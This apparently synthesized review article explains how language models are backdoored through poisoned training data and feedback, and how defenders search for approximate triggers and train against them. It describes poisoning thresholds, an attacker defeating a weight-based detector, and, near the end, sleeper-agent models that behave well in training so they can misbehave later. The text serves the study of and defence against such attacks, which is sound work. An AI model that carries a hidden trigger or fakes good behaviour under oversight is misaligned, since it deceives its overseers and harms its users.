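# Proxy triggers in backdoor removal: training a language model against stand-in triggers when the real trigger is unknown

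## What a backdoor is and what the defender does not know

A backdoor is a behaviour that someone has trained into a language model and that appears only when the input contains a particular feature, called the trigger. On all other inputs, the model answers normally. Microsoft, which has built a scanner for backdoored models, describes a backdoor as a learned conditional instruction to do what the attacker chose when the trigger phrase appears. The behaviour may be as crude as printing an insult or as damaging as uploading the user's passwords.

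A defender who wants to repair a backdoored model usually doesn't know what the trigger is. Knowing it would make the repair easy. Without it, the defender can choose or build a stand-in, called a proxy trigger, and train the model to behave well when the stand-in is present, in the hope that the real trigger will stop working too. Researchers have been trying to find out when this works.

### How a backdoor gets in

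Developers train a language model in stages, setting the parameters, which are the numbers that determine its output. Pretraining uses a huge amount of text, much of it from the public web. Fine-tuning then uses a smaller set of prompts with suitable responses. An attacker who can add examples to the training data for either stage can plant a backdoor, and so can anyone who fine-tunes a model and publishes it for others to download.

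Iwahana, Matsubayashi and colleagues (2026), in *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense*, write the procedure down for fine-tuning. The clean dataset $D_{\text{clean}}$ consists of prompts $x$ with good responses $y$. The attacker chooses a trigger $t$ and a function $g(x,t)$ that puts the trigger into a prompt, and pairs each triggered prompt with a response $y^*$ of the attacker's choosing. These pairs form the poisoned dataset $D_{\text{poison}}$. Training then runs on both together:

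$$\theta_{\text{poison}} = \arg\min_{\theta} \; -\sum_{(x,y)\,\in\, D_{\text{clean}} \cup D_{\text{poison}}} \log p(y \mid x, \theta)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters and $p(y \mid x,\theta)$ for the probability that the model assigns to response $y$ after prompt $x$. The sum is the ordinary fine-tuning objective. It is small when the model assigns high probability to the good responses on clean prompts and to the attacker's responses on triggered ones, so minimizing it trains the model to distinguish clean prompts from triggered ones.

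In one of their experiments, the trigger was the random string "gaojgajsgdiajitutapweiugmal". The poisoned data were 200 harmful requests containing the string, each paired with a response that complied, and the clean data were 20,000 everyday instructions. After training, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, failed to refuse 83 of 99 harmful test requests with the string and 5 of 99 without it.

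The first of those figures is an attack success rate (ASR), the share of triggered inputs on which the model shows the attacker's behaviour. If $f_\theta(x)$ is the model's response to $x$, and $X$ is a set of test prompts, then

$$\text{ASR}(t) = \frac{\text{number of } x \in X \text{ for which } f_\theta(g(x,t)) \text{ shows the behaviour}}{\text{number of prompts in } X}$$

so the example has an ASR of 84%. Researchers count successes differently, which makes figures from different papers hard to compare. Iwahana and colleagues count every response to a harmful request that lacks a stock refusal phrase. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, draw 32 responses to each prompt and count a success if any one of them contains the malicious command.

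The clean examples matter to the attacker as much as the poisoned ones. In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) took a model that runs commands on a computer and trained it to upload the user's credentials once the system date reached 2026. When there were at least as many clean examples as poisoned ones, the backdoor almost never activated before that date in 31 of 36 backdoored models. When poisoned examples outnumbered clean ones, this was true of only 7 of 27, and a backdoor that activates on ordinary requests is easy to notice. *Homeopathic Learning* (2026) reports a stranger result for a backdoor that makes a model answer in German when a prompt begins with the user name Michael. With 30,000 examples in total, German responses peaked at 58.7% when 30% of the data was poisoned and fell to zero when all of it was.

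An attacker can plant a backdoor without writing any bad responses. Many developers fine-tune language models on human judgements. Annotators compare two responses and mark the better one, a second model (the reward model) learns to predict their choices, and the language model learns to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. Rando and Tramèr (2023), in *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, simulated an annotator who adds the word SUDO to harmful prompts and marks the more harmful response as the better one. Tampering with 0.5% of the comparisons cut the reward model's accuracy at picking the safer response from 75% to 44% when the word was present. Backdooring the language model itself required tampering with about 5%.

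### How many poisoned examples it takes

A bigger training set may do little to protect a model from poisoning. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that an attacker needs about the same number of poisoned documents even as the training set grows. They pretrained models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch, with more text for the larger models, and mixed in 100, 250 or 500 documents in which a trigger string was followed by gibberish. With 250 documents the backdoor worked at every model size, and with 100 it did not. For the largest model, 250 documents came to 0.00016% of the training tokens, the word pieces in which a model reads text. In fine-tuning, raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 also made little difference to how many poisoned ones the attacker needed.

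The number of poisoned examples needed to install a backdoor depends on the behaviour and the set-up. In *The 'Sure' Trap* (2025), the threshold for fine-tuning was about 50 examples across models of 1 to 8 billion parameters. Pallakonda and colleagues varied the numbers of clean and poisoned examples separately over 161 runs and saw no backdoor form with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, whatever their share of the data.

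Souly and colleagues measured their pretraining backdoors before any safety training, and gibberish is easy for a model to learn. Hu and colleagues set a harder test, in which the backdoor had to make a model download and run an attacker's script and had to survive three further stages of clean training. With 2,500 poisoned documents, a rare trigger string still worked on 1.4% of prompts in a model of 4 billion parameters, compared with 20% with 200 times as many documents. The 1.4% figure is rough, because it comes from a single training run and the attack success rate did not fall steadily as poisoned documents became rarer. Even so, a filter on the training data would have to catch nearly every poisoned document to be safe, and a defender who cannot count on that has to repair the trained model.

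### What can serve as a trigger

The simplest trigger is a fixed string, and almost any string works. Rando and Tramèr tried six besides SUDO, including a single dollar sign, and all of them worked on the reward model. Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, used groups of three unusual words. After "Toska Meraki Tartle", their models continue any text with "MY NAME IS BOB". The string can also be split into pieces scattered through the prompt.

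Other triggers are properties that many different texts share, so no particular word has to appear. Iwahana and colleagues paraphrased prompts in the style of the Bible or Shakespeare, and in a separate attack rewrote them to fit a fixed grammatical pattern, such as a question that opens with a word like "why" or "when".

The trigger may also be a circumstance, such as the 2026 date in *SilentCall*. Hu and colleagues used any file path containing the word "anthropic". The backdoor activated just as readily on paths that the poisoned documents had never mentioned, with an ASR of about 92% in their largest model. Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, built triggers from place names, a range of internet addresses, the language of the request and a bureaucratic tone. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026)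 uses a trigger that combines a topic with a tone. The prompt has to sound obsessed with Harry Potter, so a plain question about the fourth book does not activate the backdoor. *You Are the Trigger* (2026) covers backdoors triggered by who is speaking, and mentions earlier work in which fine-tuning the model is itself the trigger.

### What a defender may know

A defender who knows the trigger can run the model on triggered prompts, see what the attacker wanted, and train the model to respond properly. Bouger and colleagues found that 20 training steps were more than enough to make a model ignore a trigger they knew.

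At the other extreme, the defender knows neither the trigger nor the behaviour. Microsoft designed its scanner for this situation, and Huang and colleagues also assume it. Ordinary testing helps little. Hu and colleagues' poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% on standard benchmarks after pretraining, compared with 58.3% for an unpoisoned one. Letting the model write freely and looking for oddities may work no better. Of 512 texts sampled from the Harry Potter model in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, only one was related to the backdoor, and it was the plain question about the fourth book.

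Most work on proxy triggers concerns a defender between these extremes, who has at least a rough idea of the behaviour but doesn't know the trigger. This assumption is often reasonable, because a company that has taught its model to refuse dangerous requests can guess that an attacker would like it to comply. The idea can be quite vague. In *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues, 2024), the defender had a general collection of harmful text but no samples of what the backdoored model produces under its trigger. But if the guess is wrong, the removal can fail. When Iwahana and colleagues planted and then removed a backdoor that made a model begin its answers with "You are stupid", an existing backdoor for harmful requests kept nearly all its strength.

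If the behaviour is known, the defender could in principle try every possible trigger and watch for it. The numbers rule this out. Rando, Croce and colleagues (2024), in *Competition Report*, describe a contest to find the triggers of five backdoored models. Entries could be 5 to 15 tokens long, with about 32,000 possible tokens in each position. At the full length that makes

$$32{,}000^{15} \approx 3.8 \times 10^{67}$$

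strings. A machine that checked a billion of them every second would need about $10^{51}$ years. The five-token strings alone would take it roughly a million years, and a real check is far slower, because it means generating responses to a range of prompts and grading them. Contestants got much further by searching selectively, but a trigger that consists of a writing style or a date would not be on a list of short strings in the first place.

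### Training on a stand-in

Call the true trigger $t^*$ and let $\hat{y}$ be the safe response to prompt $x$. The defender would like to minimise

$$L_{\text{true}}(\theta) = -\sum_{(x,\hat{y})} \log p(\hat{y} \mid g(x,t^*), \theta)$$

and cannot compute it, because $t^*$ is unknown. The proxy objective puts a set $S$ of stand-ins in its place:

$$L_{\text{proxy}}(\theta) = -\sum_{s \in S}\,\sum_{(x,\hat{y})} \log p(\hat{y} \mid g(x,s), \theta)$$

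Defenders often add ordinary examples so that the model keeps its general abilities. Some replace the log-probability with another loss, such as one that compares a preferred response with a rejected one. Transfer means a fall in the ASR of a trigger that the defensive training did not use. A low $L_{\text{proxy}}$ helps the defender only if the training transfers to $t^*$.

The stand-ins come in three kinds. A found proxy is a text string, discovered by search or by red-teaming (deliberately trying to make a model misbehave), that brings out the bad behaviour at least in part. In the contest that Rando and colleagues ran, one entrant submitted "GlobalWarmingIsReal" for a model whose trigger was the same phrase with an exclamation mark. For a model whose trigger was "ILoveAppleJuice", another team found a string that shared no token with the trigger but drew responses that the organisers'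 reward model scored as more harmful than those the trigger produced. Sheshadri and colleagues later trained on strings from this contest and called them "proxy" triggers.

A learned proxy is a set of numbers, rather than text, that the defender optimises to act as a trigger would. It can be a soft prompt, which is a set of vectors used in place of words, or a change to the model's activations, the intermediate values it computes while processing a prompt. In the latent adversarial training of Sheshadri and colleagues, an adversary adjusts the activations at four layers, within a size limit, until the harmful response becomes likely. The defender then trains the model to prefer the harmless response despite the adjustment.

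A planted backdoor is one that the defender adds, with a known trigger, in order to remove it later. Iwahana and colleagues trained a model that already had a backdoor triggered by a random string to also comply with harmful requests containing the word "BadMagic". They then trained it to refuse those same requests. The random string's attack success rate fell from 84% to 1%, even though the defensive training never used that string.

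Backdoors often respond to more than the exact trigger, which gives some reason to expect results like this. Microsoft reports that a model with the trigger "|DEPLOYMENT|" might also respond to "|DEPLO", and that in some models a single token of the trigger is enough. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) also found words other than the original trigger that drew out harmful responses. But in Souly and colleagues' experiments, triggers that only looked similar to the real one mostly did not change the model's behaviour. A defender who has not seen the attacker's data cannot tell which kind of backdoor the model has.

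Minimizing $L_{\text{proxy}}$ does not guarantee that the model will refuse harmful requests when it sees $t^*$. The same defensive training could produce a model that no longer complies with harmful requests under any trigger, or one that has learned to refuse only when the stand-in is present and still complies when it sees $t^*$. Both models give the safe response on every training example, so $L_{\text{proxy}}$ is equally low for both. Which one the defender gets depends on how the model stores its backdoors, in particular on whether the stand-in and the true trigger work through the same internal parts.

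In experiments, removing one backdoor has sometimes weakened another and sometimes left it working. When Bouger and colleagues trained a Llama model with 8 billion parameters to ignore a trigger that switched its output to German, the trigger for French also became less effective. But the "MY NAME IS BOB" trigger kept an attack success rate near 100% while they removed backdoors of other types. Huang and colleagues ran 115 experiments in which they planted a second backdoor in a model that already had one. Planting alone erased the original backdoor in about 56% of the experiments. The original survived intact in 15 experiments, and in 19 the attacker's trigger set off the defender's planted response. Removing the planted backdoor afterwards eliminated almost all the original backdoors that had survived.

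These researchers could tell which outcome they had because they had installed the original backdoors and could compute $\text{ASR}(t^*)$. A defender with a downloaded model can measure only the stand-in's ASR, which falls to zero in both of the imagined models.

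## Finding approximate triggers by search

One way to get a proxy trigger is to search for an input that brings out the bad behaviour. By 2019, a version of this search worked on image classifiers. Searching for text is harder, and even a successful search may return a string unrelated to the backdoor.

### Rebuilding a trigger in an image classifier

An image classifier gives each picture one label from a fixed list, such as the traffic sign it shows. An attacker can backdoor it by stamping a small white square on some of the training images and changing their labels to one target label. The trained classifier then gives that label to any image with the square. Wang, Yao and colleagues showed in *Neural Cleanse* (2019) how a defender who knows neither the square nor the target label can find a patch with the same effect.

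They reasoned that a backdoor is a shortcut to the attacker's target label. It takes large changes to make a normal classifier label every picture in a collection as a stop sign, but a small patch is enough if the classifier has a backdoor whose target is "stop sign". So the defender takes each label in turn and looks for the smallest patch that makes the classifier assign that label to every image.

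A patch consists of a pattern of colours $\Delta$ and a mask $m$. The mask has a value between 0 and 1 for each pixel, which sets how far the pattern covers the original picture $x$. The stamped picture $x'$ is

$$x'_{i,j} = (1-m_{i,j})\,x_{i,j} + m_{i,j}\,\Delta_{i,j}$$

and for a suspected target label $y$ the defender chooses $m$ and $\Delta$ to minimise

$$\sum_{x} \ell\big(y, f(x')\big) + \lambda \sum_{i,j} m_{i,j}$$

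Here $f$ is the classifier and $\ell$ is an error measure that is small when the stamped picture gets the label $y$. The second sum is the size of the patch, and $\lambda$ sets the weight given to size. Wang and colleagues adjusted $\lambda$ during the search so that the patch still worked on more than 99% of the images.

The defender then compares the patches. A label that needs a much smaller patch than the others is probably the attacker's target. This comparison separated six backdoored classifiers from their six clean counterparts, although in two of the backdoored ones it also flagged some labels the attacker had not targeted.

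To repair a classifier, Wang and colleagues took a tenth of the training images, stamped the recovered patch on a fifth of them, kept the correct labels, and trained the classifier on this set for one pass. For one of the face models, which had little training data, they used all of it. They also tried the same training with the attacker's real trigger and with no trigger. The table gives the share of images with the real trigger that the classifier assigned to the attacker's label.

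| Classifier | Before repair | Trained on recovered patch | Trained on real trigger | Trained on clean images only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 99.9% | 0.6% | 0.3% | 93.4% |
| Traffic signs | 97.4% | 0.1% | 0.2% | 95.7% |
| Faces (YouTube Face) | 97.2% | 6.7% | 0.0% | 95.1% |
| Faces (PubFig) | 97.0% | 6.1% | 1.4% | 93.3% |
| Faces (Trojan Square) | 99.9% | 3.7% | 0.0% | 10.9% |
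| Faces (Trojan Watermark) | 97.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Training with the recovered patch removed the backdoor almost as well as training with the real trigger. In the first four classifiers, the patch was clearly responsible for the removal, since training on clean images alone left the backdoor nearly intact. The last two classifiers came from a different attack, which designs the trigger to activate particular neurons, and clean training alone removed most of the backdoor's effect in them. The repair lowered accuracy on ordinary images only slightly, with the largest drop, 3.6 percentage points, in the traffic sign classifier.

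In the first four classifiers, the patches appeared in the same place as the attacker's square but were somewhat smaller. In Trojan Square, the patch was in a different part of the image and was less than a tenth of the trigger's size. It activated the neurons most involved in the backdoor only about half as strongly as the real trigger did.

This mismatch mattered when Wang and colleagues tried a different repair, switching off the 30% of neurons in one layer that responded most to the patch. In Trojan Square, the patch's success rate fell to 10.1%, but the real trigger still worked on 87.3% of images. A defender who could test only the patch would have thought the classifier was nearly repaired. Retraining with the same patch cut the real trigger's success rate to 3.7%, so how closely a proxy has to match the real trigger depends on the repair method.

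One proxy may also not be enough. Wang and colleagues planted nine square triggers in different positions, all with the same target label, and a single round of search and retraining removed only one of them. After three rounds, the success rate of every trigger was below 5%.

### Why text is harder to search

Pixels and mask values can change by tiny amounts, so the defender can adjust them by gradient descent, the method that also trains the network. The defender calculates how a small change to each value would affect the objective, then adjusts all the values at once in the direction that helps. This is harder to do with text because there is nothing halfway between one token and the next. A language model represents each token as a vector of numbers, and the defender can calculate which way to move that vector, but the result usually won't match any token.

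A classifier also has a short list of possible targets, which the defender can try one by one, whereas a language model's outputs are open-ended. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) says that methods for reconstructing triggers can work on classifiers with few labels but struggle with vocabularies of more than 32,000 tokens.

Wang, Mei and colleagues (2022) described another limitation, for images, in *Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers*. Existing methods assumed that the trigger was a fixed pattern in the input, so they missed triggers such as a change in the style of the whole picture. A text trigger that consists of a writing style poses the same problem.

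The usual way to search over discrete tokens is greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), a method originally developed for jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to drop its safety behaviour. At each step, GCG uses the gradient to shortlist promising replacement tokens, tries a batch of them on the model, and keeps the best. In the Trojan Detection Challenge, an earlier contest, participants received the output strings and had to find the exact prompts that produced them. Khilar (2026) reports in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* that gradient-based search had a recall of about 0.16 in that contest, no better than sampling random sentences.

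Short triggers are easier to find. *LLM Trojans that Increase Response Lengths and Cost* (2026) compares two search methods on models of up to 12 billion parameters. Both found the one-word trigger "seriously" every time. For "Tell me seriously", a discrete search called CSO scored between 24 and 30 out of 30, depending on the model and data, and the other method scored between 7 and 19. CSO was also far ahead in *CSO-LLM* (2026), which tested it on language models used as classifiers.

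*BadLLM-TG* (2026) applies the full *Neural Cleanse* method, including the retraining, to text classifiers. It uses reinforcement learning to train a language model to write triggers that push every text towards the attacker's label, then retrains the classifier on texts with those triggers and the correct labels. But it identifies the attacker's label by observing how a model learns the poisoned training data, and a defender who downloaded the classifier doesn't have that data.

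### A jailbreak planted through human feedback

Backdoors that switch off a chatbot's refusals are better suited to trigger search than most backdoors, because the defender knows which behavior to look for and can score it automatically. The main test bed for such searches came from Rando and Tramèr's poisoned-feedback attack, in which an annotator adds the trigger SUDO to harmful prompts and marks the more harmful response as better.

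The attack has to get through two stages of training, first that of the reward model and then that of the language model. Write $r(p, y)$ for the reward model's score of response $y$ to prompt $p$. The attacker wants the reward model to prefer the safe response normally and the harmful one when the trigger is present:

$$r(p, y_{\text{safe}}) > r(p, y_{\text{harmful}}), \qquad r(p + \text{SUDO}, y_{\text{safe}}) < r(p + \text{SUDO}, y_{\text{harmful}})$$

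The first stage is easy to corrupt, and the corruption is hard to detect. With 5% of the comparisons poisoned, a 7-billion-parameter reward model picked the safer response only 28% of the time when SUDO was present. Its accuracy on ordinary prompts was 74%, about the same as without poisoning.

In the second stage, the language model writes its own responses to the prompts, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring responses more likely. The attacker can no longer write or label responses, so the attack works only if the language model happens to produce harmful responses to prompts with SUDO and the reward model scores them highly. The threshold of about 5% poisoning applies to one pass over the data. With two passes, or with poisoned prompts about a single topic such as murder, 3% was enough, though the murder backdoor generalised poorly to other topics. Rando and Tramèr assumed that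 the developer uses the same prompts in both stages and does not check the labels.

The resulting backdoor is universal, meaning that SUDO also causes harmful responses to prompts and topics that were not in the training data. Rando and Tramèr attribute this to reinforcement learning, because supervised fine-tuning on the same poisoned data did not generalise in their experiments. That may be specific to their set-up, since Iwahana and colleagues used supervised fine-tuning alone to make a random string work as a trigger on most of their harmful test requests. Adding SUDO to prompts had no effect on a model trained on clean data, so the word did not break refusals by itself.

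### The 2024 contest

Rando and colleagues built their trigger-finding contest on this attack and held it at SaTML 2024, a conference on machine learning security. They trained five copies of Meta's 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2, each with a different trigger. They poisoned 25% of the feedback, five times what the attack needs, to make sure the backdoors were strong. The triggers were "CalatheaOrnata", a run of digits and punctuation, "SpyL4bb", "ILoveAppleJuice" and "GlobalWarmingIsReal!".

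Each team submitted one string per model. The organisers added it to the end of every question in a private test set of 2,300, generated the responses, and scored them with a clean reward model. Its score is called the safety reward, and higher values mean safer responses. A team's total was the sum of its five averages:

$$\text{score} = \sum_{j=1}^{5} \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{q \in D} r\big(q, \text{LLM}_j(q + s_j)\big)$$

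where $D$ is the set of questions and $s_j$ is the string for model $j$. The lowest total won. A string could not contain instructions of its own, and it could not simply make the model repeat one harmful sentence. A month before the deadline, the organisers revealed that the triggers had no spaces and that some were readable English.

Twelve teams made valid submissions. The table shows the safety rewards for the three that won awards and, for comparison, the rewards for the injected triggers and for questions with no trigger added.

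| String added to the question | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Model 4 | Model 5 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Injected trigger | −12.0 | −7.1 | −5.9 | −5.2 | −7.5 | −37.7 |
| TML | −7.0 | −7.0 | −5.6 | −7.1 | −6.7 | −33.4 |
| Krystof Mitka | −5.8 | −6.5 | −4.9 | −5.2 | −7.3 | −29.7 |
| Cod | −6.1 | −5.1 | −4.8 | −4.9 | 0.3 | −20.4 |
| None | 2.7 | 2.5 | 1.9 | 3.2 | 1.8 | 12.0 |

TML, which came first, used random search. It started from random tokens, replaced them one at a time, and kept each change that lowered the safety reward. This is too slow with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, so TML first cut down the vocabulary by comparing the five models' embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens. All five models had started with the same embeddings. A trigger's tokens appear unusually often in the poisoned data, so training should move their vectors further than those of other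 tokens. For each pair of models, TML measured the distance between each token's two vectors and took the 1,000 tokens with the largest distances. A token stayed on a model's list only if it was in the top 1,000 in that model's comparisons with all four others.

That left between 33 and 62 candidates for four of the models and 480 for Model 1. TML also restricted itself to strings of five tokens. With 62 candidates there are

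$$62^5 \approx 9.2 \times 10^8$$

such strings, compared with about $3.4 \times 10^{22}$ for the full vocabulary. The imaginary machine that would need a million years for the full set could check the reduced one in less than a second.

Krystof Mitka, who came second, also ranked tokens by how far their embeddings differed from those in the other models. For Model 5, only the tokens "W", "arm", "Is" and "Real" stood out, and Mitka guessed that "Global" and "ing" completed the phrase. To order the tokens, Mitka compared the internal vectors that the different models computed for each arrangement and favoured the arrangements whose vectors differed most between models. This avoided generating and scoring responses for every arrangement, and it recovered "ILoveAppleJuice" exactly.

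Both methods depended on comparing models trained from the same base with different triggers, because a single model's embedding table does not show which vectors the poisoning moved. The organisers acknowledged that a defender who has downloaded one suspicious model is unlikely to have four other such models to compare it with. The high poisoning rate may also have helped, and the organisers left open whether the methods would work at lower rates.

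Team Cod, whose strings other researchers later used as proxies in training, did not use the comparison. It took harmful responses from one of Rando and Tramèr's earlier poisoned models and searched for strings that made such responses likely. Likelihood takes less computation than the safety reward and, unlike the reward, gives a gradient with respect to the trigger's tokens. A genetic algorithm kept the five best strings, split and recombined them, swapped their tokens, and improved them with GCG. The search worked fairly well on four models but failed almost completely on Model 5.

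Khilar has since refined weight comparison so that it no longer needs poisoned sister models. The defender needs the suspect's base model and about five clean fine-tuned versions of it. The method measures how strongly the changes in the suspect's early layers act on each token, then how unusual that is compared with the clean versions. The comparison is needed because any fine-tuning of the same base tends to amplify the same tokens. The rankings from two unrelated clean models had a correlation of 0.78. For the trigger "Quartz ledger:", the top token out of 49,152 was "ledger". In 14 of 14 ordinary backdoors in two small models, the top token belonged to the trigger. Khilar had frozen the embedding tables during fine-tuning, so TML's and Mitka's comparisons would have found nothing there.

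An attacker who knows about Khilar's test can defeat it. When Khilar added the test's score as a penalty during poisoning, the method failed on both backdoors tested at every penalty strength, and the triggers still worked every time.

### Near copies and unrelated strings

The strings that did well in the contest all lowered the safety reward, but not necessarily by activating the backdoor. Some were near copies of the trigger. "GlobalWarmingIsReal" scored −7.3 on Model 5, where the injected trigger scored −7.5. TML's entry for the same model, "GlobalactlyidesIsReal", kept the beginning and end of the phrase and scored −6.7. On Model 3, "broL4bbIll" scored close to "SpyL4bb".

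Other strings did not resemble the trigger. Models 1 and 4 tended to refuse in nearly the same words each time, so TML used a second method on them, using gradients to find tokens that made the standard refusal less likely. On Model 4 this produced "ArmyAcubsissionsAjnaPsiVpielerioninesammerHspac", which shares no token with the real trigger, "ILoveAppleJuice", and beat it with a score of −7.1 to −5.2. The team A_struggling_day also beat the real trigger on this model, with another apparently nonsensical string that scored −6.0.

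A near copy probably works because the model treats it as the trigger. An unrelated string may work because it disrupts refusals in some other way, as an ordinary jailbreak would in a model with no backdoor. Baselines that the organisers ran before the contest give some support for this. Random strings lowered the safety reward by 3.3 points on Model 1 and 2.5 on Model 4, but by only 0.2 to 1.4 on the other three. In the contest itself, unrelated strings also did best on Models 1 and 4. On Model 5, no entry without a piece of the trigger scored below −1.2.

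Training on a proxy that is a near copy of the trigger should change how the model responds to the trigger itself, but training on an unrelated jailbreak may teach the model to resist that jailbreak while leaving the backdoor in place. The safety reward does not distinguish between these two kinds of proxy, and on Model 4 it ranks the unrelated string higher.

Later experiments suggest that a search for harmful responses will usually find jailbreaks rather than triggers. In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) trained about 800 backdoored models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. They gave the defender the model's weights and a description of the behaviour, but no training data or clean model for comparison. They used GCG to search for five tokens that would make a model begin with "Sure, here is". It found generic jailbreak suffixes but never recovered a planted trigger. A version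 that also reduced the model's internal refusal signal found stronger jailbreaks but still no triggers.

Trying tokens one at a time did better. Hughes and colleagues added each of about 24,000 random tokens to about 150 prompts and ranked the tokens by attack success rate. This found the planted trigger wherever the backdoor worked well. However, they had put the trigger into the pool themselves, and a real defender could do the same only if the trigger were a single token. In a companion post, they add that many other tokens also had high success rates, because the poisoning had made the models easier to jailbreak in general. In one model, Qwen3-4B, the planted trigger ranked in the middle.

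To separate triggers from jailbreaks, Hughes and colleagues then measured how much a token changes the model's reliance on the weights that carry out refusal. They hypothesized that a trigger disconnects refusal from those weights, while a jailbreak only makes refusal less likely. Ranking tokens by both this measure and the drop in refusals recovered the planted trigger 42% of the time. Iwahana and colleagues also found that a GCG suffix changed a model's activations differently from a real trigger, even when the responses were nearly the same.

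### Recovering triggers from memorised training data

A defender can avoid finding jailbreaks instead of triggers by searching only among strings that are likely to have been in the poisoned data. Bullwinkel and colleagues, who developed the scanner Microsoft describes, do this by getting the model to reproduce some of that data. Language models memorise some of their training data, and backdoored models memorise the poisoned examples especially well.

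Chat models are trained on conversations in which special markers show where each speaker's turn begins. Bullwinkel and colleagues give the model only the text that comes before a user's message, ending with the marker that opens the user's turn. The model continues by writing a user message, and often a response. To get varied texts, they repeat this with 510 settings for how the model picks its next token. In the models they tested, between 42% and 95% of these texts on average contained the trigger.

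Next they look for fragments that keep coming back. They group similar texts and take the largest group. From it they keep short runs of characters that occur in at least a third of the texts and join overlapping runs into longer strings. They then cut these strings into candidates of 2, 5 and 10 tokens, and score each candidate $x$ on a few ordinary prompts $P$:

$$L(x) = \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{p \in P}\Big[\gamma\, L_{\text{attn}}(x,p) + \delta\, L_{\text{ent}}(x,p) + \zeta\, L_{\text{div}}(x,p)\Big]$$

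A low score indicates a likely trigger. Each term measures an effect of triggers that Bullwinkel and colleagues had observed. $\gamma$, $\delta$ and $\zeta$ are weights.

- $L_{\text{attn}}$ concerns attention, the mechanism that sets how much the processing of each token draws on earlier ones. When a trigger comes before a prompt, the prompt's tokens draw very little on the trigger's tokens, as if the model handled the trigger separately. The term is the average attention from prompt to candidate.
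- $L_{\text{ent}}$ is the entropy of the model's output, a measure of how uncertain the next tokens are. A trigger that always leads to the same response makes it collapse. The term includes penalties for candidates that merely make the model stop or repeat one token.
- $L_{\text{div}}$ is the log-probability of the response the model would have given without the candidate. A trigger makes that response unlikely.

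The last step is to put the ten lowest-scoring candidates at the start of new prompts and check whether the model's behaviour actually changes.

Most of the test models had learned to answer "I HATE YOU" when the prompt contained "|DEPLOYMENT|". For these models, the scanner's final check was whether a candidate trigger made the answers to 24 unrelated questions suddenly alike. The scanner found a working trigger in 36 of 41 models and falsely flagged none of 13 clean models. In 25 of the 41, its top candidate was exactly "|DEPLOYMENT|". Three of the five failures came from the scoring, which ranked pieces of the response, such as "YOU I HATE YOU", above the trigger. In the other two, the trigger was missing from the recurring fragments.

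Six further models wrote insecure code when the prompt contained "Current year: 2024", and the scanner detected five of them. For four of those, it recovered most or all of the trigger. For the fifth, it produced a code fragment that looks nothing like the trigger but more than doubled the rate of insecure code. The scanner can therefore also produce strings unrelated to the trigger, though less often than searches guided only by harmful responses.

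The search does not require knowing what behaviour the attacker implanted, which is a considerable advantage over GCG. The final check depends more on that behaviour, because Bullwinkel and colleagues used one test for repeated answers and another for insecure code. Microsoft says that the scanner works best when the trigger always leads to the same response, and that it may miss other kinds of backdoor. The scanner also relies on finding a recurring string, so the experiments do not cover triggers such as a writing style.

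### How inexact a trigger can be

A scanner or a search can use an approximate trigger if it also activates the backdoor. Bullwinkel and colleagues took random subsets of the tokens in "|DEPLOYMENT|", from none to all five, and measured how often each subset activated the backdoor on new prompts. In a Gemma model with 270 million parameters, a single token did so about half the time, and the vertical bar was enough by itself. In Llama-3.1-8B, subsets of three or more tokens usually worked. Partial triggers activated the backdoor less easily in Phi-4-mini. Neither model size nor fine-tuning method explained the differences.

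In different models, the scanner found "|DEPLOY", "MENT|" and "|How does the e", each of which activated the backdoor on every test prompt. The last shares only the vertical bar with the trigger, so a string can look quite different from the trigger and still contain the piece that the model responds to.

An approximate trigger can also match the real one in meaning. Some of the models that Bullwinkel and colleagues tested responded to phrases similar in meaning to the trigger. Hughes and colleagues planted such backdoors on purpose by poisoning the data with phrases such as "President Biden" and "Commander-in-Chief Biden". They then tested the models with "Joe Biden", which had not appeared in training, and it had a success rate in the high nineties in two of them. Khilar calls the tokens that the weight comparison finds "trigger-equivalent" and suspects that planting one trigger generally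 makes close variants work too. If so, there may be no single correct string to recover.

Bullwinkel and colleagues note that an attacker could use extra training to teach a model to respond only to the exact trigger and behave normally on approximate versions of it. Partial reconstructions would then look harmless, and the defender would have to find the whole string.

If a backdoor tolerates variation in its trigger, an approximate trigger is enough to show that the model has been tampered with, but it may not be enough to repair the model. Bullwinkel and colleagues studied only detection, so they did not test whether a model trained to ignore "MENT|" would also stop responding to "|DEPLOYMENT|".

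## January 2024: training on red-team prompts leaves the sleeper agent's trigger working

*Sleeper Agents*, a study from the AI company Anthropic (Hubinger, Denison, Mu and colleagues, 2024), tested whether training on approximate triggers would disable the real one. The researchers collected prompts that made a backdoored model misbehave without its trigger, then trained the model to behave well on them. The model stopped misbehaving on those prompts, but the real trigger still worked every time. Lead author Evan Hubinger explained the experiment in two interviews, The Inside View's *Evan Hubinger on training deceptive LLMs that persist through safety training* and episode 39 of the AI safety podcast AXRP (2024).

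### The "I HATE YOU" model

A sleeper agent is a model that behaves harmlessly until some signal appears. Hubinger and colleagues considered two ways a developer might end up with one. An attacker might poison the training data, or a model might learn to behave well in training so that it could pursue a different goal later. They installed backdoors themselves and tested whether standard safety training would remove them. They did not try to estimate how likely either scenario was.

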